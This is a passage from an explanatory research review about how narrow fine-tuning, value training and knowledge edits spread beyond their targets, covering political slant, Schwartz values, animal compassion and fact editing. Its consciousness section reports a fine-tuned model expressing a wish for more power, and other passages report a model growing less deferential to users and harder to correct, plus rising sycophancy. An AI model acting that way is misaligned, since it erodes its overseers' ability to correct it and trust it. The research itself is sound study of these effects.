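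They call the spread of a slant to topics outside the training data ideological generalization, and they measure its breadth and its amplification. Breadth is the range of categories in which the model's answers shift. For a question p and a dimension k, such as cultural taste, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, base model)

where s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers, from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the "base model" is GPT-4.1 before this fine-tuning. A negative Δ is therefore a shift to the right. The researchers average Δ over the questions in a category and count the category if the average differs reliably from zero. They chose the categories by hand, so they can only find shifts where they thought to look. Amplification is the fine-tuned model's shift minus the shift that the original model shows when its prompt contains a few of the training examples.

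On topics other than economics, the mean shift was −0.186 for the right-leaning data and +0.168 for the left-leaning data. In a more detailed set of results in the same paper, both shifts are about 0.20 in magnitude. The table uses the more detailed results, except for the economics row, which comes from another run of the tests.

| Test questions | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training |
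|---|---|---|
| Economics, not in the training data | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| Ten political, moral and cultural topics | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Eight everyday topics | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| Negative control (hobbies, games, practical skills) | −0.02 | +0.05 |

The ten topics include criminal justice, health and history before 1900, yet stances on them shifted about four-fifths as far as stances on economics did. The shift was smaller for everyday matters such as food and drink, and nearly zero for the control. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so their confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

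The researchers also gave the models 159 forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, which can be scored without a judge. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time before training, 42% after training on the right-leaning data and 86% after training on the left-leaning data. These rates are averages over both orders of the options. Order mattered a lot for the right-trained model, whose majority choice flipped on 40% of the questions when the researchers swapped the options.

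The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. The left-leaning data moved it by +0.087 and the right-leaning data by −0.039. But the balanced data moved it further right than the right-leaning data did, by −0.060, and scientific answers about food safety moved it by −0.032, so Gemma's shift to the right looks like drift by the judge's scores. In the forced choices, however, the right-leaning data lowered its rate of left-leaning choices by 18 points, compared with 6.5 for the balanced data and 2 for the food-safety data, which suggests that Gemma did learn something from the slant.

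### Balance and tone

Training on the balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by 0.05 on average. Before training, it scored between 0.54 and 0.65 on the ten topics, where 0.50 is neutral. Afterward, it scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on all ten, and the topics that began furthest left moved the most. The researchers conclude that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to the original model, but these changes look more like a move to the middle. A model trained to weigh both sides of tax policy may simply have started weighing both sides of other topics.

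The researchers also used 85 prompts about subjects such as race science and antisemitism to draw out extreme right-wing views, and a judge scored how far the models went along. On a scale from 0 to 1, extremity rose from 0.14 to 0.40 after fine-tuning on the right-leaning economics data and to 0.29 after fine-tuning on the balanced data, so more than half of the increase did not depend on the slant. The right-leaning data also made answers to a similar set of left-wing prompts more extreme (from 0.11 to 0.31 in an earlier run). Fine-tuning probably weakened the model's general caution as well as changing its politics.

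The evidence on tone is mixed. The researchers had the academic answers rewritten in the friendly style of a chat assistant, with the same arguments. The judge's scores then shifted less (−0.13 and +0.16), and the researchers conclude that an assistant tone weakens the effect. But on the forced choices, the right-leaning data moved the model more in the assistant style (37 points) than in the academic style (27 points).

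The judge's instructions may explain the difference. The judge is told to look for implicit signals in answers that have nothing to do with politics, and to treat free markets and individual responsibility as right-leaning. If a model plans a holiday in the voice of an economist and mentions incentives and efficiency, the judge may score the answer as conservative even though it expresses no political opinion. The right-leaning data in the assistant style moved scores on everyday topics by no more than 0.08, which fits this explanation.

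Three other judge models gave very similar patterns of results (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), but they followed the same instructions, and their scores differed in size. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the left-trained model's shift at +0.15 and GPT-4o scored it at +0.24, so small differences between left and right mean little. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which studied political cues in prompts, found that results also depend on answer format. A model's multiple-choice and written answers fell on the same political side in only 70.6% of matched cases.

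### Office advice and country music

A developer is more likely to train a model on business advice than on tax theory. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* therefore includes 62 practical questions, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank. The right-leaning answers moved the model by −0.135 and the left-leaning ones by +0.131, which is 73% and 78% of the shifts from the academic data. Fifty answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant moved it by +0.152, or 90%. (If the academic shifts were really 0.20, these proportions fall to between two-thirds and three-quarters.) The consultant's slant is fairly easy to spot, for example in a warning that a full-time return to the office would burden caregivers and disabled employees. But many companies would want that advice and might not expect it to change what the model writes about criminal justice.

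Musical taste had just as large an effect. The researchers wrote two sets of answers to 100 short questions about music, one as a fan of country and the other as a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop. The country answers moved the model by −0.22 on the ten topics, slightly more than right-leaning economics did, and the pop, indie and hip-hop answers moved it by +0.15.

This is surprising because Terry found that models trained to prefer Southern or coastal sports teams gave similar political answers. One likely explanation is that the sports answers only named a team, whereas the country fan's answers include reasons. Asked what to play for children, the fan recommends "real songs with real instruments" and lyrics that aren't filthy. This answer expresses a cultural attitude as well as a taste in music, and the model may have learned the attitude. The experiments also used different models, so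 a direct comparison would need the same model and country answers with the reasons removed.

Claude wrote all of this text and might have exaggerated the link between taste and politics. As a check, the researchers trained two models on explanatory pages from think tanks. Pages from conservative and libertarian institutes moved GPT-4.1 by −0.07, and pages from progressive ones moved it by +0.11. These pages are openly about policy, so the result is weaker evidence of spread to distant topics, but it shows that the effect doesn't depend on synthetic data.

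### What a prompt can preview

To look for side effects before paying for fine-tuning, a developer can use few-shot prompting, a cheaper method that puts some of the training examples in the original model's prompt. The researchers used five examples at a time, repeated the test with five random selections, and told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift (−0.21 of −0.26 for the right-leaning data and +0.17 of +0.24 for the left-leaning data). On the ten other topics, the left-leaning examples still shifted answers by +0.15, compared with about +0.20 from fine-tuning, but the right-leaning examples produced almost no shift (−0.01, compared with −0.20). In one run, the right-leaning examples moved answers about criminal justice left by 0.11, while fine-tuning moved them right by 0.31.

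The researchers recommend few-shot prompting to preview the direction of the change and roughly which topics it will affect. That seems right for the left-leaning data, but a developer who previewed the right-leaning data this way would have concluded that it was safe.

Long prompts made of examples may move a model to the left whatever their content, which would hide a shift to the right. Prompting GPT-4.1 with examples from a snobbish lover of classical music moved it to the left by 0.11 on average, whereas fine-tuning on the same material moved it slightly to the right. Comparing opposite sets of examples cancels this effect. The model's stance differed by 0.16 between left-leaning and right-leaning prompts and by 0.40 between the fine-tuned versions, so prompting recovered about 40% of the gap. A developer with only one dataset could write a version with the opposite slant and preview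 both by prompting.

Few-shot prompting also fails to reproduce the most extreme answers, probably because a few examples can't override the model's safety training. For instance, fine-tuning on insecure code produces emergent misalignment, but putting examples of such code in the prompt did not. Prompting came closer to fine-tuning, on average, for a dataset that trains GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious. Across 20 related attitudes, the model expressed each one an average of 27% of the time with examples in the prompt and 32% after fine-tuning. The gaps for some individual attitudes were much larger. For example, the model expressed a wish for more power 87% of the time with the prompt and 51% after fine-tuning.

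### Diluting the slant

Adding unrelated material to a narrow dataset might limit the broad shift it causes. The researchers retrained the economics models on 200 slanted answers mixed with 200 ordinary ones about programming and everyday tasks. The left-leaning mixture still shifted stances on all ten topics, by +0.10 on average, about half as much as before. The right-leaning mixture shifted them by only −0.02, and just two of the ten shifts were reliable.

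The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original left lean, which the right-leaning data had to overcome. The choice of filler may have helped, because GPT-4.1 itself wrote the ordinary answers, so half of the training data taught the model to keep writing as it already did. A developer would also want to check that the mixture had not diluted the intended stance on economics by the same amount.

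Diluting the slanted data had less effect in the earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted answers about gender with 52,000 general instructions, and Llama-2-7B still shifted substantially on other topics. Their slanted answers were openly political, and there were five times as many, so the number of slanted examples may matter more than their share of the data. The 52,000 instructions also moved Llama to the left without any slanted answers, so general material is not necessarily neutral.

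### Does distance predict the spread?

The drop from political topics to everyday ones to hobbies suggests that a shift fades as questions get further from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this directly. The researchers trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview and a practical task that can reveal gender bias. The ideological shift shrank as the tests got further in meaning from the training conversations, but it still affected the practical task.

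They also trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work and excessive medical diagnosis. This training changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions but had no effect on loosely related ones or on practical tasks. They conclude that stated preferences carry over to a model's actions more readily than beliefs it learns as facts. The conclusion is plausible, but the two experiments differed in both subject and format. Views on party politics may spread further than views on medical diagnosis regardless of how a model learns them.

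Within politics, a topic's distance from the trained topic predicts much less. The economics models also answered 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, and the researchers measured how much closer each model came to Democrats than to Republicans. The gap between the left-trained and right-trained models was 0.14 on economic inequality, the topic closest to their training, but 0.24 in one survey about guns. It was 0.11 in another survey about guns, 0.13 on family and relationships, and almost zero on race and on trust in science. Part of this variation comes from the measure, since a model can't move closer to one party on a question that both parties answer alike. Even so, the results look more like a group of opinions that shift together, with some opinions outside the group, than an effect that weakens steadily with distance.

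### An inferred ideology, or opinions that go together?

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* proposes that the model infers an ideological identity from the training data and applies it to new subjects. A simpler explanation is that opinions held by the same people appear together in text, so training that makes one opinion more likely also makes the others more likely. The explanations overlap, because a model can only learn what a conservative is from what conservatives tend to write. They differ on whether the new answers come from a general ideological identity or only from associations between particular opinions.

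One odd result supports simple association as the explanation. The researchers asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The right-trained models chose the "right" options 54 to 55% of the time, compared with 47% before training and 39 to 42% for the left-trained models. After right-leaning training, models also chose starboard over port about 60% of the time, up from 47%. Political ideology doesn't include a preference for starboard, so the models seem to have connected free-market economics with the word "right", and the word with a direction. Choices between east and west, which have no such link to the words "left" and "right", stayed at 50%.

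Results from a German questionnaire suggest otherwise. The Wahl-O-Mat is a government voting guide that matches people to parties by their views on 38 policy statements. GPT-4.1 originally agreed most with the Greens. The country-music model agreed most (89%) with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, and the model trained on right-leaning economics in the assistant style agreed most (77%) with the FDP, a free-market party. Texts about Johnny Cash rarely discuss German policy, so co-occurrence between the training examples and the test statements can't easily explain the country-music result. A longer chain of associations could explain it, for instance from country music to American conservatism, and then to a position on immigration that is much the same in German.

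The two models also became right-wing in different ways. On the Political Compass, where negative scores mean economically left and socially libertarian, GPT-4.1 started at −8.4 on the economic axis and −8.1 on the social axis. The country-music model ended at +3.4 and +6.1, which is economically right and authoritarian. The economics model ended at +1.4 and −6.0, which is economically right but still libertarian. According to slides about *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing. The classical-music model also fits that description, since it moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and left on the environment (+0.08), as a snobbish professor might.

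The compass has its own weaknesses. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that its scores can change in counterintuitive ways after fine-tuning. In the economics experiment, for example, GPT-4.1 ended up slightly further right after fine-tuning on the balanced data (−3.5) than on the academic right-leaning data (−4.0). The coordinates don't show whether a model has become more conservative or started to hedge.

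Scoring models separately on economic and libertarian-authoritarian axes is better than using the single left-right score used for most of the results. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), left-libertarian prompts made smaller models more libertarian without consistently moving them left on economics. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (2025), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos found that fine-tuned models can take on positions along a spectrum from progressive left to conservative right, which a choice between two labels would hide.

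A clearer test would use opinions that follow from one principle but that political parties usually separate. A developer could train a model to favour low taxes for the sake of personal liberty, then ask it about legalizing drugs and opening borders. The model should become more permissive on both if it learned the principle, and more restrictive if it learned which opinions American conservatives tend to hold together. On a single left-right score, the more permissive answers would look like a shift to the left, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the training had backfired.

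## Does teaching a model one value change its other values?

Teaching a model one value usually changes how strongly it expresses others, often in ways that resemble how values correlate in people. However, much of the evidence comes from prompting models rather than training them, and the training data often reflects several values at once.

### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values that he argued people in all cultures recognize, and arranged them in a circle. In order, they are universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one is close to), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Neighbouring values tend to be compatible, so someone who values achievement is also likely to value power. Values on opposite sides of the circle, such as power and universalism,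 tend to conflict. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) points out that texts can still express opposing values together, for example when they describe a compromise.

The circle makes a prediction that a generalization gradient does not. On an exponential gradient, spillover shrinks toward zero with distance but never becomes negative. On the circle, teaching a value should raise its neighbours and lower the values opposite it. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, express this as a formula. They use a finer division into 20 values, spaced 18° apart, and expect the similarity of two values to be

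T = cos(18° × d)

where d is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart have 0, and opposites have −1.

*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) defines "value leakage" as a rise in one value after steering toward another, so a fall in an opposing value doesn't count. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) treats the spread between values as useful. Its method can adjust a model toward only a few of a user's values at a time, and it relies on each adjustment to move neighbouring and opposing values in the right direction.

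### Prompting GPT-4o toward power

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They collected answers to everyday questions, and an average of 46 people rated each answer on a six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The same people filled in a standard values questionnaire, so an answer could be linked to power, for example, if people who valued power tended to agree with it. The researchers then told GPT-4o in a prompt that it valued power, defined the term, and had it rate the answers on the same scale.

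The prompt raised power by 0.55 points and its neighbour achievement by 0.49. It lowered universalism, the opposite of power, by 1.10 and benevolence by 0.86. The researchers repeated this for all ten values. The table averages their results by distance around the circle, treating the ten values as evenly spaced, and compares the averages with a cosine curve scaled to match the first row.

| Steps from the prompted value | Average shift | Cosine curve |
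|---|---|---|
| 0 (the value itself) | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| 3 | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| 5 (the opposite value) | −0.18 | −0.47 |

The average shifts roughly follow the circle, but individual values often don't. The prompted value rose more than any other in only four of the ten cases. Prompting for security raised its opposite, self-direction, by 0.84, more than it raised security (0.56). Without that pair, the average shift for opposite values would be −0.37. Prompting for benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Another possible reason for the small rise is that GPT-4o already scored higher on benevolence than on any other value, so that score had less room to increase.

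The method also makes results that fit the circle somewhat more likely. An answer can count toward both power and achievement if the people who agree with it tend to hold both values, so the test builds in some of the correlation found in humans. The scores are also relative, because the researchers subtract the model's average rating across all answers. If the model rates the power answers higher, its scores for other values fall even if its ratings of the other answers don't change. The subtraction may exaggerate the falls, but it can't explain why achievement rose while universalism fell.

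Most importantly, the experiment prompted GPT-4o to answer as someone who values power, and didn't train it to value power. The model may simply be imitating how such people answer. Because its weights didn't change, the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning a model to value power would make it value nature less.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Activation steering is a step closer to training. It adds a vector to the model's internal activity as it runs, pushing the output toward a value without a prompt. Abootorabi and colleagues built such vectors for the 20 values and checked whether the similarities between the vectors matched the circle. On Qwen3.5-9B, an open Chinese model, the best method gave a rank correlation of 0.51 for the pretrained version and 0.33 for the instruction-tuned version. A correlation of 1 would mean that the similarities had exactly the predicted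 order.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers made the vectors. The better methods average the difference in internal activity between answers that express a value and neutral ones. Other methods search directly for a vector that produces the desired answers. Their vectors steered the model about as well, but their correlations with the circle ranged from only 0.03 to 0.12 on the pretrained model. Vectors that matched the circle better also changed the other values in a more human-like pattern. So two interventions can change the target value about equally well and still affect the other values differently.

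In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to give low ratings to statements about one Schwartz value, such as achievement, and to keep their original ratings for the other nine. For five of the seven values with enough test cases, all three models also shifted in the expected direction when they judged personal disputes from Reddit. Lowering conformity had no such effect in any model. The experiment shows that training a value on survey statements can also change a model's judgments in a different task. It can't show how the other values would have changed otherwise, because the models were trained to keep those ratings the same.

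### Fifteen values from preference data

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and left the other values free to change. They studied 15 values that a chatbot can express in text, including honesty, empathy, creativity, privacy and deception. They used four public datasets in which a human or a model had marked the better of two answers, and had another model list the values that each answer expressed. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it. If that answer had been marked as worse, they swapped the labels so that training always rewarded the value.

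They then trained eight versions of Llama, OLMo and Mistral models on each set with DPO, which learns from such pairs. The trained models wrote 6,360 texts about political issues, and a model again listed the values in them. In most tests, the researchers also prompted the trained model to express the target value. The table shows how often the texts expressed the target value, averaged over all 15 values.

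| Model | Original | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the instruction-tuned models, which are the kind people use, training alone added less than two points, and most of the increase came from the prompt. The study's results on related values, safety and human-like language all come from training and the prompt combined, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of training than they first appear. The pretrained models barely responded to the prompt before training, so their results are better evidence of that effect.

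Some values clearly appeared together. Models taught justice often expressed fairness, and vice versa. Creativity appeared with innovation, honesty with respect and transparency, and empathy with understanding. Sometimes the opposite of the intended value appeared. When the researchers tried to induce deception in models that had already been fine-tuned, transparency was the most common value in the texts, and deception was not among the top five. The researchers attributed this to earlier safety training.

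But these lists rank values by how common they were after training, not by how much they rose. Among the pretrained models, empathy was one of the five most common values for 12 of the 14 other targets, including violence. A value that appears for almost every target is probably drift, or something the models expressed all along. The test topics also matter. Justice appeared in about half of the texts from models trained for it on only 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% of the texts from models trained for it on 15,758 pairs. Essays on political issues give a model many more chances to mention justice than curiosity.

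### Safety and human-like language

Arora and colleagues also gave the models 500 harmful requests. Models taught empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models, while models taught violence or deception refused less often. Models taught creativity refused even less often than those two, which a developer would probably not expect. Part of the reason may be that a model just prompted to be creative treats a harmful request as a writing task.

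Teaching any of the 15 values made the models' language more human-like in at least two ways, as they showed more empathy and did more to validate the user's feelings and opinions. In the Mistral model, teaching open-mindedness had the strongest effect on empathy and emotion, and teaching humor led the model to claim to have a physical body. The models became less human-like in one way, expressing fewer desires of their own than the original models did.

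The researchers conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic. Validation is related to sycophancy but distinct from it, because a model can tell a worried user that the worry is understandable and still correct a factual mistake. The study didn't test whether the models corrected fewer mistakes. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

Validation rose for every value, including violence, so the increase fits the definition of drift better than it fits a link between particular values. The cause could be something the four datasets share, or just the presence of a prompt about values. Training a copy of each model on randomly chosen pairs from the same data would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers compared the trained models only with the originals.

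### Did the data separate the values?

The preferred answers in the datasets typically expressed several values at once. Two stronger models checked them against the list of 15 values, and one found an average of 5.3 values per answer while the other found 4.7. A pair meant to teach honesty may therefore also teach respect and fairness, in which case part of the apparent spillover from honesty to respect is direct training on respect.

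Human checkers agreed that the target value was present in 77% of sampled answers, but the rate was 99% for violence, 54% for curiosity and only 38% for empathy. Empathy may be hard to notice because people expect it from every chatbot. Still, a model trained on the empathy set may have learned a good deal besides empathy.

Swapping the labels taught the models to prefer honest answers, but it also rewarded answers that someone had judged worse, for whatever reason. These made up 53% of the rewarded answers in the empathy pairs and 55% in the honesty pairs. Scores on standard tests held up, so the damage was limited, but the training could have affected subtler traits.

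### From animals to people

Concern for animals is a convenient value to study because ordinary chatbot training rarely covers it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Document-tuning for robust alignment to animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents. One is a grant proposal to study whether pheromones calm cats in veterinary hospitals. The documents present animal welfare as a normal part of good work but never instruct the reader to care about animals. Many also include the claim that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. For comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions and answers about the treatment of animals.

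The researchers wrote a benchmark of 26 questions, such as how a city might relocate a colony of foxes. A judge model marks each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considers the animals' interests and offers less harmful alternatives. The model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. The document model also trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the difference in scores doesn't establish that documents are the better format.

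Scores on the benchmark also depend on a general ability to answer questions. Training the pretrained Llama model on 5,000 ordinary examples that did not focus on animals raised its score from 10% to between 17% and 20%. Comparing the animal model with a control model gives a fairer estimate of the value itself. The control trained on documents about urban density, which the researchers chose partly because it is also a politically left-leaning topic. After both models trained on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, the animal model scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%.

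The paper's abstract says that the advantage of document training disappears after 5,000 unrelated examples, which seems to contradict this result. The two statements refer to different comparisons. What disappeared was the documents' lead over questions and answers about animals:

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Animal documents | Animal questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
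| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document model lost about a third of its original score, and the other model caught up. But the 11-point lead over the urban-density control remained after 5,000 unrelated examples, so the concern for animals had not vanished. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) give 2,500 documents for the main comparison in *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, a summary on their organization's website, while the paper's abstract gives 3,000. The scores in the control comparison are the same in both.

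The documents never mentioned humans, yet the animal model also showed more compassion toward people than the control did. The difference was statistically significant before and after further training (p = 0.007 and 0.009). The researchers don't report the scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, and only a few questions were about human compassion. They also ran many comparisons without correcting for the number of tests.

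The animal model also gave less actionable advice than the control, and it seemed less willing to defer to users or to accept less compassion in exchange for more capability. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest the training may make models harder to correct, although established tests of power-seeking and willingness to accept correction showed no significant change.

### Which later training erodes the value?

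Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They started with a Llama model trained on 3,000 rows of text about compassion for animals, which scored 60.2% on the English questions in a newer version of the benchmark. After supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 general helpfulness examples, the model scored 35.7%. After the same amount of training on programming instead, it scored 65.2%, which is not reliably different from its starting score.

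With reinforcement learning, the score fell after training on either subject, to 15.4% for helpfulness and 30.3% for programming. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 18.7% and 32.0% because they averaged over slightly different questions.) Programming therefore preserved the value only under supervised fine-tuning. The two reinforcement-learning runs used different reward models, so the subject may not explain the difference in scores. These results also conflict with the original animal study, in which supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion but reinforcement learning did not.

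Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve advice and judgment, whereas programming uses largely separate parts of the model. But the helpfulness dataset may simply have been poor and made the model worse in general, which would also fit their data. On control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that clearly can't suffer, the model scored 56% before the later training, 22% after helpfulness training and 78% after programming training. Giving the same later training to a model that had never seen the animal documents would show how much of the loss was specific to compassion.

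A wider test of moral reasoning was inconclusive. In one run, the programming model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points on the test's 67 English questions. In another run, which also included questions in Hindi and Malay, the gap on the English questions was only 2.8 points.

### Claims of consciousness

Training can also change a model's apparent wishes by changing what it says about itself. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the GPT-4.1 model that had learned to claim consciousness also expressed a wish for more power about half the time. The size of the shift depends on how often the model expressed this wish before training.

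Conscious beings don't necessarily want power, but in stories, machines that become conscious often seek it or resist control. A model that learns to present itself as conscious may also take on the other traits of these characters. If so, a developer who trains a model to talk about its inner life in a certain way could also be changing what it says about oversight.

### Logic, human correlations or wording

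Logic explains only a few of these results. Justice and fairness overlap so much in meaning that a model can hardly express one without the other. A model that has learned that suffering matters, whoever suffers, should also care about people. But wanting power doesn't logically require indifference to nature, and GPT-4o's drop in universalism instead matches a correlation found in people.

Wording and data selection better explain other results, such as the rise in validation for all 15 values. They may also contribute to the results that look logical. The animal documents repeat phrases such as "sentient beings", which include humans. The rise in human compassion could therefore come from a general principle, from a link in human writing between kindness to animals and kindness to people, or from those phrases. If compassion for humans also rose after training on documents that discussed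 only cats, cows and foxes, without general terms, that would rule out the last explanation.

An experiment on honesty could test all three explanations at once. In the preference data, honest answers also tended to be respectful. A developer could instead train a model on honest answers that are blunt and tactless, then measure respect in unrelated conversations. If the model learns mainly from the wording, respect should fall. If it links honesty to respect because the two go together in people, respect should rise despite the tactless examples. If values spread only through logical implication, respect should not change, because an honest person can be rude.

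## How far do edits to a model reach beyond the edited item?

Editing one fact in a language model often changes its answers about other facts, including some with no obvious connection. Edits are useful for studying spillover because the developer changes a single statement, whereas the answers used in training usually express several values at once. Most of the evidence concerns plain facts, such as which team a footballer plays for. A few studies have edited biases and moral judgments and also found wide effects, but it is much harder to tell which of those effects are mistakes.

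### Rewriting one fact

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds information of its own. The block turns the token's current representation into a vector called a key, then multiplies the key by a matrix W to get a second vector, the value. Locate-and-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT rely on evidence that the values in certain layers carry facts about the subject, and ROME treats W as a lookup table from keys to values.

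To make a model answer that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain, a developer first finds the layers that matter for the answer. This is usually done with causal tracing, which swaps the activity in one layer at a time and measures how much the answer changes. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last important layer lies about a third of the way through most models, for example at layer 18 of 48 in GPT2-XL. The editing program then runs the model on text about Messi and records the key k₁ at the last token of his name. It starts from the current value and adjusts it in small steps to find a value v₁ that makes the model answer "Inter Miami". Finally, it changes W so that k₁ produces v₁.

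The edit adds r = v₁ − Wk₁ to the block's output for Messi, which pushes the model's answer towards Inter Miami. The simple update given earlier also adds a share of r to the output for every other subject, depending on how much that subject's key overlaps with Messi's. If the two keys have the same length, the share is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if a footballer's key had a cosine of 0.8 with Messi's and a cheese's key had a cosine of 0.1, the footballer would get 80% of r and the cheese 10%. Whether the model's answer about either one changes depends on how probable the original answer was and on how later layers process the addition. ROME's full update also uses statistics from ordinary text to disturb common keys less, but it can't separate keys that are almost the same.

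These models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of "Lionel Messi" is identical in "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Messi was born in". The edit adds r in both sentences, and only the later layers can prevent it from changing the model's answer about his birthplace.

An editing method can protect chosen keys by requiring that the update leave their outputs unchanged. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, derive a lower bound on the size of such an update. If a protected key has a cosine of d with the edited key, the update must be at least 1/√(1 − d²) times as large as it would otherwise need to be. This factor is 1.7 for a cosine of 0.8 and 7.1 for 0.99, and no update works if the keys point in the same direction. A larger update can also do more damage to unprotected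 keys.

### What should change when Messi moves

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it. In its opening example, if Messi's team changes, his league should change too, and probably his country of residence, but not his birthplace. The researchers built RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits with roughly 20 to 25 test questions each. For each of 54 relations, such as "mother" or "sibling", they listed by hand which other relations depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. Other questions check whether the edit holds when the subject is called by another name, whether the model can combine the new fact with facts it already had, and whether unrelated facts stay the same.

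The evaluation included only edits that had worked and only questions whose original answers the model knew before the edit. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject. But after ROME edits, GPT-2 correctly answered only 27% of questions whose answers followed logically from the new fact, and only 38% of questions about facts that should have stayed the same. When these models failed, they gave the old answer 27% of the time and otherwise avoided the question or gave some other wrong or irrelevant response.

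The models could work out many of a new fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but they did worse when it was written into their weights. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, beat ROME by 29 points. These models are now several generations old, and accuracy with ROME rose with model size, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

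### Counting wanted and unwanted ripples

A single accuracy score can hide the difference between an edit that spreads too little and one that spreads too much. Huang and colleagues therefore use two rates. For each edit, they list facts that should change with it and facts that should stay the same, and calculate

positive ripple rate = facts that now have the correct new answer / all facts that should change

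negative ripple rate = facts that were right before and are wrong now / all facts that should stay the same

They made one edit at a time to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, with each of five methods.

| Editing method | Positive ripple rate | Negative ripple rate |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47% | 65.92% |
| MEMIT | 58.17% | 65.85% |
| PMET | 58.93% | 66.28% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83% | 71.19% |
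| GLAME | 68.23% | 54.46% |
| Average | 62.53% | 64.74% |

On average, an edit corrected 62.53% of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.74% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The two rates are not quite comparable, because a fact counts as corrected only if the model gives one particular answer, but counts as broken if the model gives any wrong answer. The second rate also slightly understates the loss of knowledge, because the total includes facts the model already had wrong, which an edit can't break.

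The facts on the "should stay" list are mostly about the edited subject itself, so changes to them do not mean that one edit destroys two-thirds of what a model knows. If the edit gives the United States a new president, the list includes the country's capital, currency and language, which are among the facts most likely to be affected. This probably also explains why AlphaEdit has the highest negative rate even though it is designed to protect existing knowledge. The keys it protects come from a general sample of knowledge, and the keys for facts about the edited subject are nearly impossible to protect.

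The negative rate rose as the keys of the preserved facts got closer to the edited key. The positive rate was often highest at a moderate distance. Very close keys help when the related fact needs a similar new value, but they are a problem when the new values differ, as with a new president and a new first lady, because a matrix can't easily map two nearly identical keys to very different values.

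### Ripples between unrelated subjects

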